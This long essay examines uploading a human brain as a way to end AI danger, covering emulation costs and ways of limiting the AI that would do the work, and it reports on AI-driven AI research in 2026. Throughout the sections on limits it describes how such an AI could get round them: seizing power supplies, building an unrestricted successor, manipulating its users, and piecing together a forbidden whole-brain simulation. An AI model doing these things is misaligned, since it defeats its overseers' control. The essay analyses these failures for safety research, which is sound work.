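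Changes in a synapse are hard to measure because the methods that show it in molecular detail also destroy it, so a researcher can look at each synapse only once. Researchers can instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, treat them alike and destroy some at each stage. This gives a series of snapshots, though neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain.

The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows how many a project would need, because nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one of the brain's 100 to 1,000 or so types of neuron.

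A very capable AI might replace many of these experiments with simulations of individual molecules, but at present this is far too expensive. One group simulated ten seconds in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. The simulation took about 2,400 hours of processor time and covered only one chain of reactions. The memo estimates that a useful simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. An AI could make simulation cheaper by inventing better algorithms, but it could not make neurons mature faster. A more intelligent AI might therefore save months, though the team would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

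Small errors in an emulation could matter a great deal. Antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and lack of sleep impairs their memory. Linssen and Koene mention that scientists have linked a common variant of the COMT gene, which affects the breakdown of dopamine, to better working memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem right at first and then gradually change, as a person can after years on a drug.

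Some people think an upload could be useful without learning anything. A commenter on davidad's plan imagined uploading a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the preceding months. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn would still know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because research builds new knowledge on other new knowledge.

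Davidad expected any process he knew of to produce uploads with this memory limitation. He thought such uploads might be enough if people can break hard problems into small pieces that nobody has to remember, but he was very unsure. He added that Yudkowsky considered them useless for reducing the danger. They certainly could not spend a thousand years thinking about AI safety if they kept forgetting what they had worked out.

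### From a mouse to a person

Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it should have labelled another protein cannot rescan that person. It has to find such omissions in animals first. In the memo's rehearsal on mice, the team would compare the emulation's behaviour with the original animal's. A cautious team might go on to monkeys. An AI could help find out why an emulation failed, but each new attempt would take another animal and several more weeks.

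If general AI has arrived and does all the work it can, the memo allows 3 to 12 months for the functional model, 2 to 4 for the mouse and 2 to 4 for the human scan. These steps must mostly be done in sequence, so they take 7 to 20 months in total. Even the shortest total is slightly longer than the memo's minimum of about six months. The functional model accounts for most of the range. It could take only three months if two batches of neurons are enough, one to find the rules and another to confirm them.

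The human scan would require 16,000 microscope-years of imaging, so a team could finish it in three months only if 64,000 microscopes were ready. The world now makes a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so factories would have to build them while the neuroscientists worked on the functional model. Although davidad expected factory work to be the last job AI would take over, people could do it because the microscopes are fairly simple. By the memo's estimate, 2,000 workers could build 16,000 of them in three months if suppliers could deliver the parts. A project that wanted to keep its AI weak could therefore hire people for the factory work.

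The team can run the emulation once it has a scan, a functional model, enough computers, and a simulated body and surroundings. The team would still need time to see whether the upload learns and changes as a person would.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Most of this plan assumes that an accurate enough copy of a brain's parts will think, whether or not anyone understands how. The economist Robin Hanson defends this view in his book *The Age of Em*. He argues that brains evolved to process signals, so the features that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of the brain's chemistry. Engineers have already made artificial ears and eyes that work without copying everything in the originals.

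Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, argued in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that this approach probably won't work. He pictures Hanson's kind of upload as a huge list of neurons, with each one's properties and connections. The kind he thinks possible would look more like ordinary machine-learning software. Programmers would understand what each component was for, and a scan would supply one person's memories, beliefs and desires.

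One of his examples concerns oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow during suckling. Certain neurons release it together in pulses every few minutes. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers needed decades to reproduce it in a model built up from the neurons, because no synapses or electrical junctions link these cells. In the 2008 model that succeeded, the neurons communicate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals.

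Another example is food poisoning. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two molecular processes seem to be responsible, one ending about three hours after the meal and the other about eight hours after it. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would get results that made no sense. Byrnes also quotes a book, which he had not checked, as saying that scientists have known the wiring of the thirty or so neurons that control part of a lobster's stomach for decades and still cannot fully explain what they do.

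People who build a model without knowing what its parts are for can't tell whether they have measured the right things until the model suddenly starts behaving correctly. Until then, they don't know how to fix it. Somebody who understands what a part does can judge whether leaving out some of its chemistry matters, and perhaps find a simpler substitute. Understanding the brain would not necessarily take longer than copying it without understanding. Byrnes reasons that about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body, so the brain can have at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, and there may be just as many odd kinds of neuron and synapse to catalogue.

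Byrnes still wants somebody to map a human brain, because both approaches begin with a map and he thinks making it will be the slow and expensive part. He also says he would like to be wrong, because a copy that nobody understood would be hard to turn into something more powerful and dangerous.

The later work on flies counts somewhat against Byrnes. Shiu's group got most of its predictions right without a theory of what most of the neurons are for. But its model covers only simple behaviours and cannot learn, whereas several of Byrnes's examples involve slow changes inside cells. Byrnes himself has warned against relying on one of his examples, the failure to upload a worm. Davidad, who had worked on that problem, was still hopeful about uploading humans.

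A commenter who had attended the 2023 workshop agreed that building a brain from its neurons would be too complex and expensive, and suggested copying its behaviour instead. Researchers would record real mice with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like them. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. The commenter wrote that, strictly speaking, this requires no neuroscience. But the result would be a simulation, not an emulation, so nobody could rely on it in unfamiliar situations.

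An AI might also figure out how the human brain works. Byrnes's examples show how long this kind of work has taken people, and an AI much better at neuroscience might need far less time. But if he is right that uploading requires this understanding, no narrow program could provide it. Otherwise, narrow software and a large human staff might be enough, at least for an upload that cannot learn.

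## Ways to limit the AI, and how the task strains them

If uploading needs a general researcher and the project uses an AI in that role, its users will want to limit what the AI can do. Suppose they order it to "upload this volunteer". The volunteer has agreed to have her brain destroyed, and the users want one working upload and nothing unexpected.

Designers can't make the AI highly capable at neuroscience but incompetent at everything else. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so nobody can set the two at different levels of ability. Greater ability and resources also help the AI carry out almost any instruction, so it has a reason to acquire them unless its designers remove that reason everywhere it arises.

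Very tight limits can make an AI useless. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes a hypothetical AI that can only write mathematical proofs. A simple program checks each proof, reports whether it is valid and then discards it. Such an AI might be safe even if it were far more intelligent than people, but nobody has a plan for averting catastrophe using only the knowledge of which theorems are provable. Yudkowsky and others have considered looser limits, most of which would let an AI do at least part of the upload.

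### Bounded tasks and mild optimization

A bounded task is one that the AI can finish. "Upload this volunteer" looks bounded, since it concerns one brain and ends with one running program. However, people who give an order can overlook ways of carrying it out that they would never consider themselves. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the example of wishing one's mother out of a burning building, a wish that an explosion could grant by throwing her clear. Similarly, an upload that ran for ten seconds in terror would satisfy the order, so the users would have to specify much more of what they meant.

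Even a precise order doesn't ensure that the AI stops. Suppose it scores 1 if the upload works and 0 if it doesn't. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates the problem with an AI whose task is to paint a car pink. The AI can never be certain of success, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance. An uploading AI could therefore build a spare scanner, then a spare laboratory, then take control of the electricity supply, each time to slightly raise the chance of successfully uploading the same volunteer.

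The users could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. It could then stop early, but it wouldn't have to, because seizing the electricity supply also meets that threshold, as does building a second AI without the limit and leaving the job to that. The users want mild optimization, in which the AI makes a reasonable effort at every stage and creates nothing that tries harder. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

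The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial answer called a quantilizer. In simplified form, it starts from the range of plans that might ordinarily come up, ranks them by expected results, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 percent. This makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as before. A disastrous plan that had a one in a billion chance of coming up now has at most a one in ten million chance of being picked.

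Unfortunately, plans that would produce an upload are also rare among ordinary plans. If one plan in a million would work, a quantilizer set to the top 1 percent would succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. The users could narrow the choice to the top millionth, but the chance of picking the disastrous plan could then rise to one in a thousand. Choosing from the plans of skilled laboratories would improve the odds, though no laboratory yet has a plan that works.

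### Low impact

A low-impact AI avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. Arbital's *Low impact* explains the hope that "few side effects" will be simpler to define than "no bad side effects", since defining "bad" requires a full account of what people value. One version penalises the AI for differences between the world after its plan and the world if it had done nothing. This limit should keep an AI from filling the countryside with self-replicating machines to scan one brain.

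A penalty on large effects also discourages the ones the users want. An AI that cured cancer under such a penalty might kill other people to keep the death rate steady. An uploading AI might prevent the upload from talking to anyone, since anything she said would change the world. The users could exempt the effects of her existence, but then the penalty would not cover harm caused by a flaw in how the AI made her. If the upload is supposed to end the danger from advanced AI, her effect on the world also has to be enormous.

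Stuart Armstrong noticed another way that dividing the work among several AIs can defeat the penalty. If two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference.

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes a narrower measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a selection of other goals. This seems a good way to discourage an AI from trying to seize power. But acquiring thousands of microscopes and a very large computer would make the AI better able to pursue nearly any goal, so the users would have to set the penalty low enough to allow this.

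Even without a formula for which effects are acceptable, a good measure of impact could help the AI decide what to ask its users. The AI could list the effects of its plan in order of size and ask about the largest. For the volunteer's upload, this would bring the most important decisions to the users' attention.

### Answering questions only

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle. People would ask it which experiment to do next, or whether an emulation's odd behaviour came from the scan or the functional model. They would do the work themselves, so the oracle would never touch the volunteer's brain. This arrangement suits a project led by people, and it covers the job Sandberg thought hardest to automate, which is noticing what the whole approach has left out.

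*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* judges that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs" but still "not particularly safe", because people may fall for manipulative answers or become dependent on them. For uploading, the risk depends largely on the length of the answer, because long answers are harder to check. A laboratory can test a short answer, such as that the model lacks a certain protein. But a complete functional model could contain millions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a design for a nanotechnological scanner would be almost as hard to check. If people trust the oracle and build and run such things, it is acting through them, even though it can only answer questions.

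### Known algorithms with no self-modification

Another proposal is to build the AI from algorithms that people understand and forbid it from rewriting itself. Its advantage would come from running on a very large number of computers, while people continuously monitored what it was working on. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* says this would make several safety problems much simpler. Nobody knows how much the AI's makers would give up by forbidding self-improvement, so it is unclear whether such an AI could be the first to reach the ability needed.

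Forbidding the AI to modify itself may not be enough. People can't rewire their own brains, but they found mental arithmetic slow and invented calculators. An AI that found itself slow at reasoning about synapses might likewise build a separate program that thinks better. This would be hard to spot in an uploading project, because writing programs that learn as neurons do is part of the job. The finished upload is also a new mind, possibly faster than any human, so a rule against creating other minds would need an exception for the upload.

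One commenter on the Arbital page saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems helping to design AI. The commenter argued that if people can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's doesn't make the new ones much harder to control. If the AI is building things against its users' wishes, the commenter added, they have already lost control. The reply was that AI will probably help make AI more capable but not easier to control. The early program Eurisko, for example, improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to its maker, Douglas Lenat.

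The AI might not want to improve itself. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI capable of self-improvement would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system, even if that system were its own improved self. This is somewhat reassuring, but it gives the users no control, and an AI that learned how to preserve its aims while improving itself would have much less reason for caution.

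### Checking with the user

A task-directed AI told to upload the volunteer would still have many things to ask its users, such as whether the upload should be able to form new memories and how fast she should run. The moment just before scanning is an obvious time to stop and check, because scanning destroys the brain.

But an AI that depends on its users' instructions also has a reason to influence those users. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* explains that by default such an AI will expect more success when its instructions are easier to carry out. It might persuade the users to accept an upload that can't learn, since plasticity is the hardest part to emulate, or to choose someone whose brain has already been preserved. Either suggestion could also be sensible advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* observes that people's goals are partly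 unsettled, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between advising and manipulating them.

### Would it be as safe to predict the user?

In Arbital's comments, Christiano gave a more exact version of his objection that consulting people adds little safety. He described turning any genie that is safe with people involved into a "pseudo-genie". When the original would consult someone, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the answer and acts on the prediction, and only occasionally asks. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too, or if it made a wrong prediction.

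He went further, claiming that with sensible users, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. An AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user won't give an order that gets the user killed. He also doubted that any AI could carry out instructions safely without being able to make such predictions. He set aside one difficulty, that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where something hostile was about to replace the user.

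Yudkowsky (2015) replied that the first claim seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he expected the predictions to fail at the most critical moments. Suppose a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI reasonably predicts "red" again. The error is obvious to the person, but the AI couldn't have foreseen it from its experience.

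Small omissions might also add up. Suppose a person would make some vital remark at least once in any hundred rounds of instructions. In each round, the AI is right to predict that the person won't make it, but if the AI predicts this in all hundred rounds, the remark never appears.

In uploading, an AI could easily misjudge what its users would approve. The users might have approved leaving nine kinds of protein out of the functional model after seeing that emulated mice behaved normally without them. The AI then predicts that they will approve a tenth omission and doesn't ask, though they would have refused if they had seen the resulting mouse. Asking the users helps only if they have a result to examine. If nobody can tell whether an omission matters, asking them is no safer than predicting their answer.

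Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might predict a programmer completely by examining the programmer's brain molecule by molecule and committing some mindcrime in the process. An AI that can upload a volunteer has nearly everything it needs to do this. Its first successful upload would provide the accurate predictor that Christiano's design requires, but it would also give the AI an excellent way to learn to manipulate people.

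Yudkowsky claimed only that tasks might bring the problem down to "insanely difficult". During the exchange he also allowed that an AI acting on its own judgement might be only 1 percent harder to build safely than a genie. That would be true if nearly all the difficulty lay in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and to keep doing so as it changes.

### A ban on modelling minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes the limit that conflicts most directly with uploading. A behaviorist genie may understand matter and technology as deeply as it can, but may model minds only in a few approved ways. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behavior and avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

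The ban is meant to prevent several dangers. An AI with only crude models of its users would struggle to manipulate them. It would not commit mindcrime by running models of people so detailed that they were conscious. It would find it somewhat harder to improve itself if it couldn't think deeply about its own mind. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop it from modelling distant, hostile superintelligences, in case its ideas about what they would do began to influence it.

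Arbital calls this a very severe restriction, partly because it rules out obvious ways of teaching an AI what its users want. But it is also one of the few known limits that might make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something important. An AI that understood only materials might still carry out some pivotal acts.

Uploading requires a detailed model of one particular mind. Under a strict ban on modeling minds, the AI could still design the microscopes, gels and computers, and it could probably trace the wiring, since that is anatomy. It could not work on the functional model, which is the part that most needs a general researcher. People would have to work out at their own pace how neurons learn, and the estimate of 7 to 20 months for the whole project would no longer apply.

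The users could add the volunteer to the list of approved models, but even this one exception would defeat most of the ban's purpose. The AI would have a complete human mind to study, and much of what it learned about influencing her would work on other people. It might also run thousands of faulty versions of her while looking for one that worked.

The ban on modeling minds would be hard to enforce whatever the task. One design is an AI that notices when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. It would have to notice this reliably even though people affect almost everything a laboratory deals with, including deliveries of chemicals. The other design is an AI built from known algorithms and given little ability to model people. Its makers would approve each new subject before it could think about it. In an example on Arbital, this AI raises a new question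 about people every second. The monitors would then have to judge 86,400 requests a day.

It would help to have a test for whether a program is a person. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes a "nonperson predicate", which returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that clears almost nothing is easy to write but useless. A useful one would have to clear powerful programs, and there is extreme disagreement about which programs are conscious. In the uploading task, even a perfect test could screen only the parts and the experiments, because the upload is itself a person and could not be cleared.

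Keeping an AI ignorant of a subject is also difficult. *Epistemic exclusion* poses the problem of building an AI that predicts the rest of the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so the AI might build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* adds that such exclusions are probably "metastable", because the AI may find it has to undo them to do its job. An order to upload somebody would create that pressure immediately.

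Christiano thought the ban wasn't worth considering until people ran out of more urgent ideas. He would be shocked if anyone gave up so much ability for safety, and thought doing so would take extraordinary coordination. This objection has less force against uploading during a moratorium, which already assumes such coordination. He also objected that if an AI was more or less under control only until it started thinking about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way. This second objection applies fully to an uploading AI, because its users would be trusting it with every synapse of the volunteer's brain while believing that it would become dangerous if it understood her.

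### Neurons and small circuits, but never a whole person

As a possible solution, Arbital suggests that the AI could model neurons, synapses and perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small blocks of the brain's outer layer), but never a whole brain. If the parts behaved correctly, people could have some confidence that the whole would too. The AI's order would become "prepare everything needed to upload this volunteer", and people would assemble and start the emulation without the AI.

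The compromise is meant mainly to avoid mindcrime, and it does this fairly well, because two cortical columns are unlikely to be a person. But if size were the only limit, the AI could still simulate the volunteer's whole brain, two columns at a time. It could simulate one pair, save its output signals, feed them into the next pair, and continue through the brain, going back as often as necessary. The users would therefore have to monitor how the AI combined its simulations as well as how big each one was.

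It also gives some protection against manipulation, since two columns reveal little about what would persuade anyone. That protection would end if the AI could observe or communicate with the finished upload, so the users would have to keep the two apart. The AI would also need to understand its users well enough to follow orders and ask sensible questions. Arbital considers allowing a special model of the programmers' intentions that is too crude for manipulating them, but it is not obvious that a model good enough for following orders and asking questions would be too crude for manipulation.

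The compromise does least to prevent self-improvement. Cortical columns learn, and an AI that worked out their rules would learn something about how to build a mind. Leaving out plasticity would reduce this danger, but the upload wouldn't be able to remember what she was working on.

It is also doubtful that the method would produce a working upload. Hormones and other chemicals carry signals far beyond two columns, and much of what governs sleep and emotion lies outside the cortex. The AI could study small circuits there too, but errors too slight to detect in any one circuit might accumulate across a brain. If the assembled emulation behaved strangely, the AI could not examine it as a whole, so people would have to diagnose the problem. They might relax the rule for mice and let the AI practise on complete mouse emulations, which would help with general mistakes but not with problems specific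 to human brains.

If Byrnes is right that uploading requires understanding what the brain's parts are for, small circuits won't be enough. If he is wrong, small circuits might be enough, but then the project would need a general AI mainly for speed.

### Counterparts in the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky was mostly writing about an AI whose designers could decide how it thinks. Today's developers choose a training method and data, and the system's abilities emerge from these. Taylor et al. (2016) restated several of the limits as questions for machine learning, including how to train a system to pursue its goals with few side effects. Ten years later, some of the limits have partial counterparts in machine learning.

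| Limit | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | Users give an AI agent one job at a time | Any guarantee that it makes only a reasonable effort |
| Questions only | A chatbot without access to tools | Developers often connect the same models to tools |
| Known algorithms | Engineers know the training method and can freeze the trained network | Nobody can read most of what the network has learned |
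| Low impact | Penalties for side effects in research on simplified decision problems | A measure that works in the real world |
| Checking with the user | Systems that ask before acting | Protection against steering the user |
| No detailed models of minds | Leaving some material out of the training data | Language models learn from human writing, which is full of information about minds |

Checking with the user is the closest to ordinary practice. In its design guidelines, for example, Microsoft advises developers to have an AI system ask for clarification or do less when it is uncertain what the user wants. This catches misunderstandings only if the system recognises its own uncertainty, which it fails to do at the tenth barrel.

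Present systems are furthest from meeting the ban on modelling minds. To predict the next word of an argument or a love letter, a language model has to learn something about the people who write them. Developers could try to filter psychology and neuroscience out of the training data, but an uploading project needs the neuroscience, and the model would still learn about people from novels and emails.

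The rule against self-improvement conflicts with the field's current direction. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call self-improvement a goal "currently exciting the field". The two Meta researchers instead recommend building AI that is better at doing research with people, which they consider safer and easier to achieve. An uploading project that followed this advice would look much like davidad's.

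Users also have no standard way to measure how well training has instilled any of these limits. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) says that there is no agreed measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, and proposes one. For most jobs, people could estimate the gap by looking at the result, but the users who ordered the upload would have to estimate it by looking at a mind that nobody has seen running before.

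## Whether the task brings back the dangers of a general, self-improving AI

Critics of the plan think that limits like these come too late. In their view, any AI able to upload the volunteer would already be the kind of machine that the plan sets out to avoid. Their argument runs:

1. Uploading a person takes original research in neuroscience, chemistry, microscopy and computing.
2. An AI that can do all of this without people can also do research on AI.
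3. An AI that can do research on AI can improve itself, or somebody can use it to build a stronger one.
4. So the danger from general, self-improving AI returns before the first upload exists.

People usually make only part of this argument. The forum discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* deals with a different pivotal act, in which an AI would design tiny machines to destroy the chips that AI runs on. One participant objected that the job would take a much more general AI, not just one with extraordinary skill at designing such machines. Others have made a similar argument about neuroscience. A commenter on davidad's plan doubted that anyone could get close to uploading by 2040 without help from AIs powerful enough to make the plan pointless.

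### Running a mind and designing one

A shorter objection is that by the time anyone can run uploads, AI must already exceed human ability, because it could then at least run a human mind, and that runaway self-improvement would follow. One participant in an online discussion of pivotal acts called this the standard objection.

This argument depends on confusing the upload with the AI that made it. A running upload would prove that a computer can do whatever that person could do, but only once the upload starts, which is the outcome the plan's supporters want. It wouldn't prove that the AI that traced the neurons and fitted the functional model could ever think as well as the upload. Copying something often takes much less ability than designing it. A scanner, for example, can reproduce a page of mathematics without being able to do mathematics. If Hanson is right that an accurate enough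 copy of the brain's parts will think, a project could make a mind with tools far less capable than that mind.

The upload need not be superhuman, either. It would match one person in ability, and on chips connected as they are today, it would probably run at most about five times faster than that person, according to the 2026 memo on uploading during a moratorium.

Part of the short objection still holds. If Byrnes is right that uploading requires an understanding of how the brain works, then whoever makes the upload, person or machine, will know a good deal about how to design a mind. The computers needed to run an upload also have to be ready before the upload is. A commenter on davidad's plan guessed that running one upload would take 300,000 times the computing power that GPT-4 needed, then admitted that one of his factors was ten times too high. Even by the corrected figure, the machine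 could run about 30,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, and it might well exist while the neuroscientists were still at work.

### Leaving the general thinking to people

The full argument applies to an AI that does the research unaided, so one reply is to have people do the work that needs a general mind. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives some idea of what this would look like. Its organiser asked Davidad how he would spend his first week with a billion dollars, and he said he would start several research organisations, each with a technical leader working on one problem.

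None of the ten items on his list requires an AI that could do research on AI. They include two ways of labelling membrane proteins, an X-ray beamline devoted to brains, organoids that contain a range of human nerve cells, a robotic assembly line for microscopes, and finishing the upload of *C. elegans*. The list also includes a machine-learning team, which would learn to turn a labelled map of a nervous system into equations that predict its activity.

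*First human upload as AI Nanny* reaches a similar preference while looking for the simplest and safest AI that could watch over the world's computers and stop dangerous people. It considers an upload for the job but judges that uploading technology is lagging. It names a group of people equipped with narrow AI as one of the two most plausible substitutes.

Human leadership does answer the objection for the project's own AI, but it makes the project slower. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and other developers would not wait. The commenter who doubted the 2040 date also thought that if enough computing power and understanding of brains did exist by then, something else would probably have used them to overtake the uploads. A project led by people therefore needs either a very long moratorium or a lot of luck that AI advances slowly elsewhere.

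### Dividing the research among narrow systems

A second way to avoid a general AI is to give each job to a separate narrow one. A program that traces neurons or steers a microscope can't do AI research, however good it becomes at its job. But someone still has to decide whether a failed prediction comes from the tracing, the labelling or the model, and what to try next. If people decide, the project is human-led again, with the same delays, and if a general AI decides, the critics' argument still applies to that AI.

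A general AI might be an excellent neuroscientist but a poor AI researcher if its training had covered a great deal of chemistry and no machine learning. But fitting a model to recordings of neurons is itself machine learning, so in doing the job the AI would learn some of what its makers had left out.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that shows the overlap. The company gives each of its new Claude models some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so real training is unlikely to speed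 up 52 times. An uploading project would need this same skill to make an emulation run quickly without changing what it does.

Anthropic also expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. If so, skills in other sciences would probably carry over to AI research too. An AI that could do all of an uploading project's research without people could very probably do AI research as well, so the critics' argument is strong on this point.

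### Ability, access and motive

An AI that could improve itself won't necessarily do so. It would need access to its own network, or to a computer large enough to train a successor, and something that led it to use that access. Arbital notes that giving an AI bounded tasks does not automatically stop it from improving itself.

An uploading project could keep the AI from accessing its own code for most of the work, because the images, recordings and experimental results it needs don't give it that access. Keeping the AI separate becomes harder near the end, because it would have to help get the emulation working on the large computer. Its users could give it a smaller machine for tests and have people install the final version, but they would then lose much of its help with problems that appear only at full scale.

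Salib's argument that an AI might fear its own more capable successor gives some reason to expect restraint from the AI. But the critics also warn that somebody could use the AI to build a stronger one, and that danger doesn't depend on the AI's aims. A perfectly obedient AI would do AI research if its owner asked it to, and a stolen copy would do the same for whoever stole it. Evidence that an AI does what its users intend therefore doesn't reduce this danger. The project would also need trustworthy users, good security and some way for outsiders to check what the AI was working on.

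### Slow laboratories and fast software

Some people find the slowness of biology reassuring, because even a very clever AI would have to wait for neurons to mature and for factories to make microscopes. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one participant called this the "manufacturing overhang" question of how long a superintelligence that appeared today would need to build the factories it required, starting with current tools.

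Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, applies to this sort of delay. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If waiting for cells and chemicals took up a quarter of the time in an uploading project, even an AI that did everything else instantly would finish the project only four times faster.

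This delay protects people from being surprised by an upload, but it protects them much less from the AI, because AI research doesn't require growing neurons. Experiments on AI take computing power and time, but a team can run many of them while one batch of cells grows. If the uploading AI, or a copy of it, were free to work on its successor, the delay would give it more time to do so. The delay helps only if something else prevents that work. People would then have months to study how the AI behaves before anyone scans the volunteer.

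### AI research by AI in 2026

The argument about self-improvement was hypothetical when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated genies. By 2026, developers were using general AI systems for a substantial part of their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detail about this.

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

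| Measure | Figure | Source | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code written by Claude | over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic | Lines of code are a poor measure of progress |
| AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August, from under 1% in February | Mint | AI helped to rate AI's work |
| Agents' working time per day of human work | 3.1 days in mid-August | OpenAI | Counts time spent, not results |
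| Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person had to step in | over half, across six months | OpenAI | Leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome |

An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of computer actions by itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard way to measure how much of their R&D work AI leads, so nobody can compare the companies directly.

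Both companies say people still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI's agents write code, monitor experiments and solve technical problems, but very little of their output is high-level planning. Anthropic had found no area of its research where Claude worked fully on its own. In the critics' terms, people were using AI to build stronger AI, but AI was not yet doing it alone.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. A doubling matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

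A study published on 5 November cast doubt on the August finding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is a combined score from many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

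METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this estimate was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

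Anthropic's private estimate in August was closer to METR's than its public wording suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the August report in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

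Outsiders can't check most of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what was driving the speed-up might show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, found it hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

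Comparing individual gains with company-wide gains suggests how far there is still to go. In informal polls by METR, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and AI explained the whole doubling in progress, Amdahl's law would imply that a little over half of the work was going 12 times faster and the rest no faster at all. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true share of work sped up is probably different. But large gains for individual researchers have clearly produced much smaller gains for the company.

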